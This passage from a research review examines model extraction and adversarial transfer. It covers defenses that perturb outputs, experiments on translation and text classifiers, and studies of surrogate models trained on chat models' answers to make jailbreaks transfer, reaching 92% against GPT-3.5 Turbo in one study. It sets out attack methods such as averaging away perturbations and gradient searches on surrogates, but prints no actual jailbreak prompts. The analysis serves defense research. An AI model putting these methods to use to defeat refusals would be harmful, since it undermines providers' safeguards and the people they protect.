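An imitator who suspects that the answers are perturbed can ask about several slightly altered copies of the same image, such as cropped or mirrored ones, and train on the average answer. The copies still show the same thing, so the unperturbed part of the answer stays much the same. If the perturbation varies from copy to copy, averaging cancels some of it out. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a smoothing attack in *Neural Honeytrace*, and found that it also weakened several watermarks for classifiers.

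In the cat example, suppose the imitator asks about four altered copies. The provider moves two answers a quarter of the way toward car, returning 60% cat, 15% dog and 25% car, and the other two a quarter of the way toward dog, returning 60%, 40% and 0%. Separately, these answers push the weights 15° and 18° off the correct direction. Their average is 60% cat, 27.5% dog and 12.5% car, which pushes the weights along (0.8, 0.15), less than 3° off. The average for cat is still far from the classifier's original 80%, but the errors in direction mostly cancel because they fall on opposite sides.

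If the provider had moved all four answers toward car, their average would be as misleading as each answer. Asking about the same image several times doesn't help when the provider always changes the answer in the same way. This may be why Orekondy and colleagues found that neither repeating queries nor cropping and mirroring the images defeated their defense.

Other attackers try to undo the perturbation directly, by constructing a function that estimates the clean answer from the perturbed one. Chen and colleagues consider these attacks the greatest threat to their own defense. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) report a perturbation that resists adaptive attacks significantly better and reduces usefulness less. They also say that earlier perturbation methods cannot effectively stop the latest adaptive attacks. This view is more pessimistic than that of Orekondy and colleagues,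 and probably a better guide to current attackers, who have had years to study the older defenses. Even so, averaging over ten copies takes ten times as many queries, so perturbing answers can make a query limit more effective.

### Accurate copies and useful surrogates

Orekondy et al. measured their defense by the stolen copy's accuracy and did not test whether attacks found on the copy transferred less often. Chen et al. likewise aim to worsen the copy's performance, and the survey describes Kariyappa and Qureshi's defense in terms of the copy's accuracy. Papernot et al. and Juuti et al. measured transfer, but their imitation experiments did not involve misleading answers. The closest thing to a test of such answers is Juuti et al.'s comparison of labels with probabilities.

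Withholding probabilities looks more useful when judged by attack transfer than by clone accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues judged it largely ineffective because copies trained on labels alone were often almost as accurate. On one standard set of photographs, they lost only 0.2%. But in Juuti and colleagues' digit experiment, withholding probabilities lowered transfer from 65% to 48%. A provider concerned about attacks might therefore reasonably withhold probabilities, even if this does little to stop theft.

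A defense that makes a copy less accurate may not make its attacks transfer less well. The copy that prediction poisoning reduced to 69.8% accuracy on digits was still slightly more accurate than Papernot and colleagues' trackpad surrogate, whose images fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time. The two experiments used different targets and queries, and a poisoned copy's gradients may match the target's less closely than those of a copy trained on too little data. But prediction poisoning changes the direction of the gradient with respect to the copy's weights, whereas transfer depends on the gradient with respect to the image, and disrupting the first doesn't necessarily disrupt the second. Wallace and colleagues, who adapted prediction poisoning to translation, tested its effect on transfer directly.

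## Does perturbing outputs cut transfer? Tests on translation and text classification

Two groups of researchers have altered a language system's answers, trained an imitation on them, and counted how many attacks found on the imitation also worked on the original. Wallace and colleagues tested translation. A year later, *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers that sort text by topic or sentiment. Altering the answers usually made attacks transfer less often but never stopped transfer entirely, and some alterations made attacks transfer more often.

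### How close the translation copies came

BLEU, the translation score, counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words a translation shares with a reference. Wallace and colleagues give several English versions of one German sentence, including "other places in the country had similar rooms" and "other sites in the country had similar rooms." The version with "sites" shares 7 of its 8 single words with the other, 5 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 triples and 3 of its 5 runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, with a deduction for translations that are too short:

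(7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^¼ = 0.25^¼ ≈ 0.71,

or 71 points out of 100. Changing one word to a near-synonym costs 29 points here, so a perfectly good translation can score well below 100. In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

The same score can measure two different things. Comparing a copy's translations with human ones gives its clone accuracy, and comparing them with the target's translations gives its fidelity. For English to German, the copies of the three commercial systems scored as follows on news text:

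| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's BLEU against human translations | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Copy's BLEU against human translations | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| BLEU between copy and target | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Transfer of attacks that flip one word | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Transfer of nonsense attacks | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

A nonsense attack starts with a sentence whose translation is threatening or vulgar. The attacker replaces its words until the English is gibberish that the copy still translates the same way. The attack transfers if the commercial system also gives that translation.

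Nonsense attacks transferred least often from the copy of Systran, which was the closest to its target, and most often from the copy of Google's system, which was the least close. Three systems are too few to establish a pattern, and some may be easier to fool than others, whatever copy the attacker uses.

Against Google, attacks from a model trained on human translations transferred 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.5% for attacks from the imitation model, so imitation added 8.7 points. The test used 200 sentences, so the difference is about 15 attacks.

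### Choosing the most misleading translation

Wallace and colleagues based their defense on prediction poisoning, the method of returning answers that push a copy's training in the wrong direction. An image classifier can work out how changing the probability of each class would affect that training. A translation system chooses among 5,000 to 50,000 tokens at every step, which makes the same calculation impractical, so they used a search instead. For each sentence, the system does the following:

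1. It produces its normal translation and 100 alternatives, using five methods that differ in how much they leave to chance.
2. It discards every alternative that scores below a set BLEU threshold when compared with the normal translation. Wallace and colleagues tried thresholds of 90, 80 and 70.
3. For each remaining alternative, it calculates how training on that translation would move an imitator's weights. It can't see those weights, so it uses ten snapshots of another translation model, saved at different points in training.
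4. It returns the alternative that would push the weights at the largest angle to the push from the normal translation. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the largest angle is smaller than average, it returns the normal translation.

A customer might therefore get "sites" where the system would normally write "places." Depending on the threshold, the system returned its normal translation 62% to 73% of the time.

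For the test, Wallace and colleagues used a German-to-English model of their own as the target. They gave the imitator the same design and trained it on translations of the same German sentences the target had learned from. They then ran nonsense attacks on 400 other sentences.

| Threshold | BLEU between copy and target | Transfer | Reduction | Share of transfer added by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
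| No defense | 69.7 | 38.0% | – | – |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% | 5.5 points | 21% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% | 8.5 points | 32% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% | 11.0 points | 42% |

The last column counts only the 26.5 points of transfer that imitation added to the 11.5% baseline. At a threshold of 70, the defense removed

(38 − 27) / 26.5 = 11 / 26.5 ≈ 42%

of them. As a share of all the attacks that transferred, the reductions are smaller, at 14%, 22% and 29%.

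The 42% depends heavily on that rough baseline. If half of the 38% would have transferred without imitation, as in the comparison with Google, imitation would have added only 19 points, and the same 11-point reduction would be 58% of what it added. The defense would look better, but the attacker would still succeed 27% of the time. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need an average of 3.7 attempts per success instead of 2.6.

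Chance may also explain some of the reduction. With 400 sentences, two measured transfer rates can easily differ by about three points even if the true rates are the same. The 11-point drop is too large for chance to explain, but the 5.5-point drop is less certain.

### Transfer fell as the copies diverged

These results are still some of the best evidence that degrading the copy makes the attack less effective. Transfer fell by between half a point and one point for each one-point drop in BLEU between copy and target. Even a small loss of similarity seemed to matter, since the first loss brought the largest drop in transfer, although sampling error makes the exact shape of the relationship uncertain.

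At the other end of the range, with a threshold of 70, the copy and the target scored 53.5 against each other, lower than the 62.1 for two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. By this measure, the defense more than undid the effect of imitation, yet attacks from the copy still transferred at more than twice the 11.5% baseline rate.

Perhaps imitation passes on weaknesses that word overlap doesn't capture. The 11.5% figure may also be too low, because each of the models behind it saw only half the data. The transfer rate between the two models that scored 62.1 would help settle this, but Wallace and colleagues don't report it. If that rate were around 27%, the defense would have removed nearly everything imitation added, and an attacker with their own good training data would have no need to imitate.

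### What the defense costs

In the example Wallace and colleagues give, the defense lowered the target's own BLEU from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. The copy lost 1 BLEU point more than the target, and only that difference counts as a benefit, because a provider could lower both scores equally by running a worse system. The target's 0.8-point loss is larger than the 0.5-point gap between Google's system and its copy on news text, though the languages and test sets differ.

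The computing required is probably a greater obstacle. For every sentence, the provider has to generate 100 extra translations and calculate gradients for those that pass the threshold. Running this work in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks and hope for more effective and scalable defenses.

They also mention that a simpler option for this particular attack is to use a language model to check whether the English input is grammatical, since nonsense inputs are not. This would almost certainly take less computation than 100 translations. It wouldn't catch a well-formed sentence with one word changed, as in some of the word-flipping attacks.

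The test setup favored the attacker because the imitator shared the target's design and training sentences, which real imitators rarely know. When Wallace and colleagues gave an imitator a different design and different sentences, its BLEU against the target fell from 69.7 to 63.2 without any defense. The setup also favored the provider, which chose its misleading translations using the same general type of model as the imitator. Those translations might mislead a different type less.

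### Text classifiers that return less

He and colleagues tested defenses that need much less computation. Their targets were versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that others can download and train further for a particular task. Some targets sorted news articles (AG News) or blog posts by topic, and others judged whether reviews on Yelp and the US pages of Trustpilot (TP-US) were favorable. The imitator also started from the public BERT and trained it on the target's answers. It usually sent the target different texts from those the target was trained on, such as articles from CNN and the Daily Mail for the AG News classifier. At Google's prices for similar services, the answers would have cost between $7 and $520.

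To attack, He and colleagues used the copy's gradient to find the words that most affected its decision, then put typos in those words. They measured transfer as the share of the resulting texts that the target misclassified.

The undefended target returned a probability for each class. He and colleagues tried two ways of altering these probabilities. One was to add random noise. The other was to change the temperature, a number τ that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread:

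new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / (p₁^(1/τ) + p₂^(1/τ) + …).

Suppose the classifier gives three topics probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to about 96%, 3% and less than 1%, and a temperature of 5 flattens them to 44%, 31% and 25%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely topic's probability approaches 100%, which is the same as returning only the label. The order of the topics stays the same, so a customer who wants only the most likely one still gets the same answer.

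On AG News, the results were:

| What the target returned | Clone accuracy | Transfer | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 90.5% | 47.5% | 94.5% |
| Label only | 90.0% | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Sharpened (τ = 0.5) | 90.3% | 33.1% | 94.5% |
| Flattened (τ = 5) | 90.9% | 53.3% | 94.5% |
| Light noise | 90.1% | 40.3% | 94.3% |
| Moderate noise | 90.2% | 35.4% | 94.3% |
| Heavy noise | 89.0% | 20.0% | 76.4% |

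Returning only the label is the most attractive of these. It reduced transfer by 14.5 points, more than the translation defense did, with no loss of accuracy and no extra computing. Moderate noise reduced transfer almost as much but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Either defense would make the service less useful to customers who use the probabilities, for instance to send uncertain cases to a human.

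Heavy noise reduced transfer the most but made the target classifier wrong about a quarter of the time. The copy was then more accurate than the target, at 89.0% against 76.4%. He and colleagues suggest that the noisy probabilities still carry useful information. A likely reason is that random errors largely cancel out over more than 100,000 training examples, whereas a customer who asks once gets the full error.

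The 20.0% figure probably excludes mistakes caused by the noise itself. The noisy target misclassified 23.6% of ordinary articles, so a count of all its mistakes on attacked articles should have been higher than 20.0%. He and colleagues may, for example, have tested the attacks on the target without noise.

### Alterations that help the attacker

He and colleagues ran the same defenses on all four tasks, and the transfer rates varied a good deal:

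| What the target returned | AG News | Yelp | Blog posts | TP-US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 47.5% | 35.5% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| Label only | 33.0% | 21.6% | 51.4% | 40.2% |
| Sharpened (τ = 0.5) | 33.1% | 20.6% | 61.5% | 50.9% |
| Flattened (τ = 5) | 53.3% | 36.1% | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Light noise | 40.3% | 29.2% | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| Moderate noise | 35.4% | 25.4% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
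| Heavy noise | 20.0% | 16.6% | 32.8% | 28.3% |

Returning only the label reduced transfer on every task, by 8 to 15 points. Heavy noise did too, but it cut the target's accuracy to 63.2% on TP-US and 62.2% on blog posts.

On TP-US, attacks transferred more often with four of the six alterations. Light noise raised the rate from 48.6% to 55.0%, and flattening raised it to 58.7%. The increases with sharpening and moderate noise were one or two percentage points and could be due to chance.

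Flattening increased transfer on all four tasks, though by very little on Yelp. This makes sense because flattening removes no information and makes small probabilities larger, so the copy learns more from the probabilities the target gives to wrong answers. Engineers who compress a large model into a smaller one often raise the temperature for this reason. A provider that flattened its probabilities to make them seem less informative would be helping the imitator.

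The reason light noise helped attackers on TP-US is less clear. Noise during training sometimes keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, and Demontis and colleagues found that attacks usually transferred better from image classifiers trained that way. But the same noise reduced transfer on AG News and Yelp, and He and colleagues don't explain the difference. A provider would have to test an alteration on its own task before relying on it.

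### More queries and different designs

The results so far come from imitators that sent the target as many texts as it had in its training set. When He et al. used five times as many, transfer rose from 47.5% to 53.6% on AG News, from 35.5% to 43.3% on Yelp and from 64.9% to 76.5% on blog posts, but fell slightly on TP-US, from 48.6% to 47.3%. So on three of the four tasks, limiting an imitator to a fifth of the queries would have reduced transfer by 6 to 12 percentage points.

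They also varied the target's design while keeping a small BERT as the copy. On AG News, 47.5% of attacks transferred to a target of the same design. When the target was RoBERTa or XLNet, two similar language models from other developers, the rate was between 27.7% and 36.4%. This drop was often larger than any achieved by altering the target's outputs without ruining its accuracy. When the copy was a larger BERT, 59.3% of attacks transferred to a target of the same design, but 37.2% transferred to the small BERT.

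Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, offer a possible explanation. They trained 63 text classifiers, attacked them by replacing words with synonyms, and varied one feature of the surrogate at a time. The way a model splits text into tokens affected transfer most. On AG News, mismatched tokenization lowered transfer by an average of 29 points under one attack algorithm, compared with 20 for mismatched architecture and 7 for a different number of layers. Under another algorithm the order was the same, but no mismatch lowered transfer by more than about 3 points.

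BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet use different sets of pieces to break up unfamiliar words, so a typo that turns a word into misleading fragments for BERT may do less harm to RoBERTa. The models also differ in how easily they fail. Yuan and colleagues found that, within the BERT family, models trained on more text better resisted transferred attacks. RoBERTa trained on much more text than BERT, so some of the drop may occur because RoBERTa is harder to attack, and have little to do with the copy.

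This suggests that providers gain something by keeping a model's design secret. But an attacker can train copies of several designs and use whichever works best, and many classifiers are built on a few public models.

### The missing baseline

He and colleagues found their typo attack much more effective than three attacks that don't use gradients, whose success rates on AG News ranged from 16.1% to 25.6%. They seem to have run all four attacks on imitation models, since each attack's success changes with the number of queries used to build the imitation. The comparison therefore supports using gradients, but it doesn't show how much of the transfer came from imitation. Measuring that would have required a surrogate trained without the target's answers.

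Yuan and colleagues' results give some idea of what such a surrogate could do, because their classifiers learned from the original labels and did not imitate one another. Between BERT-family models, attacks on AG News transferred 39.6% of the time on average. Subtracting this from 47.5% would be meaningless, because one figure comes from a synonym attack and the other from a typo attack. But the 39.6% suggests that baseline transfer between similar text classifiers can be high.

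If the baseline for typos were also around 40%, the drop to 33.0% from returning only labels would overstate the protection. An attacker whose copy transferred that poorly could switch to a model trained on public data and get back to around 40%, so the provider's real gain would be about 7 points rather than 14.5. This is less of a problem in Wallace and colleagues' laboratory test, because even the strongest setting left transfer well above the measured baseline.

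### Clone accuracy is a poor guide

The AG News copies were nearly equal in accuracy, between 89.0% and 90.9%, but their transfer rates ranged from 20.0% to 53.3%. Returning only the label cut transfer by nearly a third, while lowering the copies' accuracy by only half a point, or about seven articles in a test set of 1,457. A researcher who measured only accuracy would reasonably conclude that the defense had failed. On TP-US, copies trained on full, flattened and lightly noisy probabilities all had 85.3% accuracy, but their attacks transferred 48.6%, 58.7% and 55.0% of the time, respectively.

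Across the seven AG News settings, the correlation between a copy's accuracy and how often its attacks transfer is about 0.92, mainly because flattening gave the highest figure on both and heavy noise the lowest. But differences in accuracy too small to measure reliably go with large differences in transfer. Changing the design of the target or the copy weakens the connection further. With a small BERT as the target, a large BERT copy was slightly more accurate than a small one (90.7% against 90.5%), but its attacks transferred 10 points less often.

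The translation test gave a similar result. In Wallace and colleagues' example, the defense reduced the copy's BLEU score by about 5% but reduced transfer by 14% to 29%, depending on the threshold. Fidelity, measured by the BLEU between copy and target, tracked transfer more closely. He and colleagues did not report fidelity, so their results can't show whether it would also have tracked transfer more closely than accuracy did for classifiers.

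Many evaluations of defenses still don't measure transfer. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark covers ten defenses for language models. It reports the copies' accuracy and fidelity and how well detectors work, but not whether attacks on the copies also work on the target.

### From typos to chat models

Both studies used models that are very small by current standards, and neither tested attacks on refusals. A typo attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong topic, whereas a jailbreak is more like the targeted attacks on image classifiers, whose success depended more on the quality of the copy. Perturbing answers might therefore protect chat models against jailbreaks more than it protected text classifiers against typos, but we can't confirm that from these experiments.

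*Model Leeching* (Birch, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to attack a chat model through a copy. The team spent $50 to collect about 83,000 usable answers to reading-comprehension questions from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and trained a much smaller model on most of them. They then added misleading sentences to the passages and kept the ones that worked best on the copy. This raised the attack's success on ChatGPT by a modest 11%, compared with 26% on the copy. They chose among ready-made distractions instead of following a gradient, and they tested no defense.

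Wallace et al. and He et al. also assumed that the imitator would train on whatever answers came back, which an adaptive attacker would not do. If a classifier draws fresh noise for every answer, an imitator can average much of it away, as with images, so the 35.4% for moderate noise is probably too optimistic. Returning only the label should hold up better because there is no noise to remove, although an imitator could still recover some of the missing detail by making more queries to find where the label changes.

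## Does a closer surrogate make jailbreaks transfer better?

Angell and colleagues tested attacks on refusals, unlike the studies of translation and text classification. They compared 20 open chat models, then trained surrogates on three targets' answers to see whether this made jailbreaks transfer better. Two other groups trained surrogates on commercial models' answers and reported headline results that are more dramatic but harder to interpret.

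### Scoring a jailbreak

A chat model generates its words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Angell and colleagues therefore score ten answers to each jailbreak, using the average score as its strength and the highest as its success.

Suppose eight answers are refusals that score 0, one gives vague hints and scores 0.5, and one is complete and scores 1. The strength is 0.15 and the success is 1. An attacker wants high strength on the surrogate, as a sign that the jailbreak works reliably there, but needs only one good answer from the target. To calculate a transfer rate, Angell and colleagues took the jailbreaks whose strength on the surrogate passed a threshold set between 0.5 and 0.9, then averaged their success on the target.

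For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. A study that collected one answer per prompt could easily have missed the harmful answers. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said even ten answers are far too few to catch rare failures.

### Comparing two models' activations

Angell and colleagues' similarity score is the share of neighbor pairs that two models have in common. The prompts come from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Here is a small version with four prompts, in which each has only one nearest neighbor:

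| Prompt | Neighbor in the target | Neighbor in the surrogate, before imitation | Neighbor in the surrogate, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | Keeping yeast | Flour prices | Keeping yeast |
| Keeping yeast | Baking bread | Baking bread | Baking bread |
| Flour prices | Household budget | Baking bread | Baking bread |
| Household budget | Flour prices | Flour prices | Flour prices |

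Before imitation, the surrogate and the target agree on two of the four neighbors. Between them they have 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 different pairs, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. After imitation they agree on three neighbors and have five different pairs, so the score is 0.60. In general, if two models share a fraction s of their neighbors,

similarity = s / (2 − s).

The study used 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbors for each, so two models that arranged the prompts at random would share about one neighbor per prompt. A score of 0.28 means that two models share about 44 of the 100 neighbors, and a score of 0.42 means they share about 59. Because the score uses only neighbors, it can compare models with different sizes and tokenizers.

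Similarity measured on harmless prompts may still miss what matters most for jailbreaks. A listener at Angell's talk pointed out that a model would arrange harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, yet would refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible, but replied that harmless prompts give a weaker form of similarity, so finding a correlation even with them is a stronger result.

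### Twenty open models

Angell and colleagues applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They sent each one to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and had about two million answers to score.

For each pair of models, they calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Given one jailbreak that worked on the second model and one that failed, the measure is the probability that the one that worked was stronger on the first model. Random guessing would give 0.5. They calculated this in both directions and averaged the results. Two models that resist almost every jailbreak would still score highly if the same few worked on both, so the score is not a transfer rate.

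Similar pairs never scored low on this measure, but some dissimilar pairs scored high, and Angell calls the overall correlation loose. A provider therefore can't assume that making a surrogate less similar will stop jailbreaks from transferring.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which might mean that similarity matters more for the large models that companies sell. But only six of the 20 models were that large, giving just 15 pairs, four of them within a single family. Models from one family tend to be similar, but they also share training data and perhaps refusal training methods, which could make them fail in the same ways for reasons other than similarity. Angell said in the talk that similarity might be a proxy for whatever causes transfer.

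In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the final version of the study, Angell and colleagues also report that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. They think ordinary language acts on representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. The nonsense text that gradient searches usually produce fits neither description well, and Angell remarked that such text no longer works so well on most current models.

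### Making a surrogate more similar

To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues increased it. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained the smaller model of each pair, the surrogate, on the larger one's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the surrogate on its own refusals of harmful requests. Without those refusals, Angell said, this kind of training leaves a model that refuses nothing.

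Similarity rose sharply at first and leveled off well before the surrogate finished one pass through the answers. Qwen 2.5 14B imitating Gemma 2 27B gained the most, rising from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs, Qwen 2.5 7B imitating Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B imitating Qwen 2.5 7B, gained between 0.10 and 0.12. These gains are large, since few of the 20 models had scored above 0.5 with any other model.

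When a small Llama model imitated a larger one, the similarity between them hardly changed. Angell and colleagues suggest that a surrogate's capacity limits how close it can get, and that models in the same family have often already learned from each other or from the same data. An attacker who has a close relative of the target may therefore gain little from imitation. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies a more extreme case, where the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model. Using only the public model's activations, a predictor could tell with about 75% accuracy or better whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 that it had not seen before.

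Transfer increased for all three pairs at every threshold. Angell described the gains with the fixed set of 33 jailbreaks as a little marginal, though larger for the largest pair. The gains were larger for jailbreaks that a gradient search found on the surrogate itself. The improvement was still slight for the smallest pair, but it was almost 50% for the next and even greater for the largest.

A 50% increase means imitation accounts for a third of the final transfer rate, less than the half to 70% that Wallace and colleagues found for translation.

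Angell suspects that the gains grew because of the surrogate's size, but it's hard to tell from three pairs that also differ in family and target. Transfer also didn't simply follow the similarity curve as training went on. Angell and colleagues attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at only one layer, when a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. In an early version of the abstract, they wrote that greater similarity "causally" increases transfer, but they changed the word to "systematically" in the final version, which is easier to defend.

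The results compare each surrogate before and after training on the target's answers. Some of the improvement could have come from the additional training itself, regardless of where the answers came from. Ruling this out would require a second surrogate trained on another model's answers to the same questions.

### Answers from a different model

Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made a rough version of that comparison in an earlier study, *LoFT*. They reasoned that a gradient search explores only prompts close to a harmful request, so a surrogate needs to match its target only on those prompts. They trained two versions of Vicuna, a public chat model, on commercial models' answers to questions that resembled harmful ones. They then searched for jailbreaks on the trained surrogates and had people judge whether the commercial models' answers to those jailbreaks were actually harmful.

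They report that success rose by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude. All three gains came from surrogates trained on the answers of a model other than the target:

| Source of the surrogates' extra training | Success on ChatGPT | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT's answers | 14.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4's answers | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
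| Claude's answers | 43.6% | 8.7% | 0.0% |

Imitating the target added about ten points for ChatGPT and nothing for GPT-4 or Claude. A surrogate trained on Claude's answers was much more useful for attacking ChatGPT than one trained on ChatGPT's own. Shah and colleagues think this is because each commercial model also wrote the questions it answered, and Claude's questions were closer to the harmful requests and covered the space around them more densely. If they are right, the questions mattered more than which model answered them.

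That would make it harder for a provider to protect its own model. In this experiment, OpenAI could have prevented every attempt to copy ChatGPT and still faced the most successful attack, because the training data came from Anthropic's model, whose answers OpenAI can't alter.

The first row of the table isn't a clean baseline. Vicuna's developers had already trained it on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers, so even the surrogates with no extra training were imitations of an earlier ChatGPT. Using more public models also helped the attacker more than imitating the target did. When Shah and colleagues searched for jailbreaks on four public models at once, without extra training, 20.8% worked on ChatGPT, compared with 14.6% from the two models trained on ChatGPT's own answers. Training on Claude's answers raised the four-model figure to 35.6%.

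GPT-4's results also show why it matters how a study defines success. After the surrogates had trained on GPT-4's answers, the share of attacks that GPT-4 responded to rather than refused rose from 37% to 90%. But only about 1% of these responses contained what the attacker had asked for. GPT-4 mostly wrote about football, because the attack text happened to include that word. If every response other than a refusal had counted as a jailbreak, the imitation would have appeared very successful.

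### Harmless answers from commercial models

Mu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, trained a surrogate on a commercial model's answers to almost entirely harmless questions, as Angell and colleagues later did with open models. Their surrogate was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and their targets were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They made three attempts at each of 50 harmful requests and counted a request as successful if a classifier judged any of the target's three answers harmful. They tried both a gradient search and a method that evolves new jailbreaks from human-written ones.

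| Target's answers used in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, gradient search | GPT-4o mini, gradient search | GPT-3.5 Turbo, evolved jailbreaks | GPT-4o mini, evolved jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 32% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 2% | 80% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 2% | 80% | 50% |

The rise from 0% to 92% is the largest effect of imitation in any of these studies. Against GPT-4o mini, the same method succeeded on one request out of 50. On a second set of 60 requests, which were more specific, the gradient search reached 52% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0% against GPT-4o mini. The target's resistance apparently mattered more than the quality of the copy. This fits Demontis and colleagues' formula for image classifiers, in which the target's sensitivity also affects transfer.

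The 0% in the first row is also less informative than it looks. The gradient search had failed on the untrained surrogate too, so there were no jailbreaks to transfer. Further training often weakens a model's refusals, and here it made the surrogate easy to attack. Mu and colleagues give success rates on both the surrogate and GPT-3.5 Turbo for several starting models:

| Starting model | Answers used in training | Success on the surrogate | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
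|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Alpaca's original answers (apparently) | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-3.5 Turbo's | 96% | 0% |

The second row seems to be a surrogate trained on the public answers that come with the Alpaca questions. If so, an attacker could have reached more than half of the 92% without querying GPT-3.5 Turbo, and imitation would have added the other 42 points, or 46% of the total. This may understate what an attacker gains from OpenAI's answers in general, because an older OpenAI model generated the Alpaca answers.

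The last four rows count against the idea that imitation is enough. These surrogates all learned from the same 20,000 answers, and the search jailbroke them almost every time, but none of the jailbreaks worked on the target. Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version share a design and a tokenizer, but Meta gave the Instruct version further training, including training to refuse. The search needs a surrogate that refuses, but a lack of refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 7B Chat also has refusal training and its jailbreaks didn't transfer either. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why training on harmless answers works when it does.

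The test used only 50 requests, with three attempts at each and a classifier as judge, so the exact figures probably wouldn't carry over to other settings. But the difference between 92% and 0% is too large to be due to chance. An imitator has to start from a suitable model as well as collect answers.

### Why text transfers and images usually don't

Some chat models accept images, and an attacker with a model's weights can jailbreak it by using gradients to alter an image until the model stops refusing. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues, and separately Rando and colleagues, tried to find images that would jailbreak more than one such model. They largely failed, even though altered images often transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models.

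*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. An attack on the input can transfer between models that respond to inputs the same way, but an attack on a model's internal representation transfers only if the other model's is arranged the same way, which is much less likely.

They prove this for a simple case. A network turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its representation, and computes its output as

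f(x) = w · φ(x),

where w is a list of weights. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, p and q. Network A stores them as (p, q) and outputs the first, so w = (1, 0). Network B stores them as (q, p) and outputs the second, so w = (0, 1). Both networks output p for every input, and any change to the input that fools A therefore fools B. Now suppose an attacker can reach inside and add 1 to the first stored number. A's output rises by 1. B's output stays the same, because B never uses its first number.

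Real representations have thousands of numbers, and two models may differ by something more complicated than a swap. If B's representation is a random rotation of A's, the best attack on A's representation has on average only about

√(2 / πH)

of its effect on B, where H is the length of the list. For H = 4,096, the figure for Llama 3 8B, that is 1.2%. Half the time, the effect even goes in the wrong direction.

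Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on real models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the input image worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the original, or slightly less well, while changes to the internal layers mostly didn't transfer. For language models, they optimized lists of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. These made the attacked models produce harmful answers but had almost no effect on other models, even those whose representations had the same length.

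Image jailbreaks resemble this kind of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, explains that text enters a model through a shared tokenizer, while images pass through a "projector" specific to each model. The projector turns the image into numbers that the language model can use, and different developers' projectors may arrange those numbers differently. Gupta and colleagues found that image jailbreaks could transfer when two models' representations after the projector were similar enough. They also developed text jailbreaks on pairs of image-reading models and tried each on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and was often higher on models built around the same language model.

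This account only appears to conflict with that of Angell and colleagues, who attribute the transfer of text jailbreaks to similar representations. Networks A and B would score 1 on the nearest-neighbor similarity measure, because swapping or rotating the stored numbers leaves the distances between prompts unchanged. The measure therefore doesn't capture the exact arrangement that an attack on representations needs. It shows which inputs a model treats as alike, which is probably closer to what matters for a text attack.

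This distinction makes copying a closed model more promising for text jailbreaks than for image jailbreaks. The model's text answers show how it responds to inputs but much less about how it represents them internally, so a surrogate trained on those answers would probably still be poor for developing image jailbreaks. A defense against imitation may therefore add little protection against image jailbreaks.

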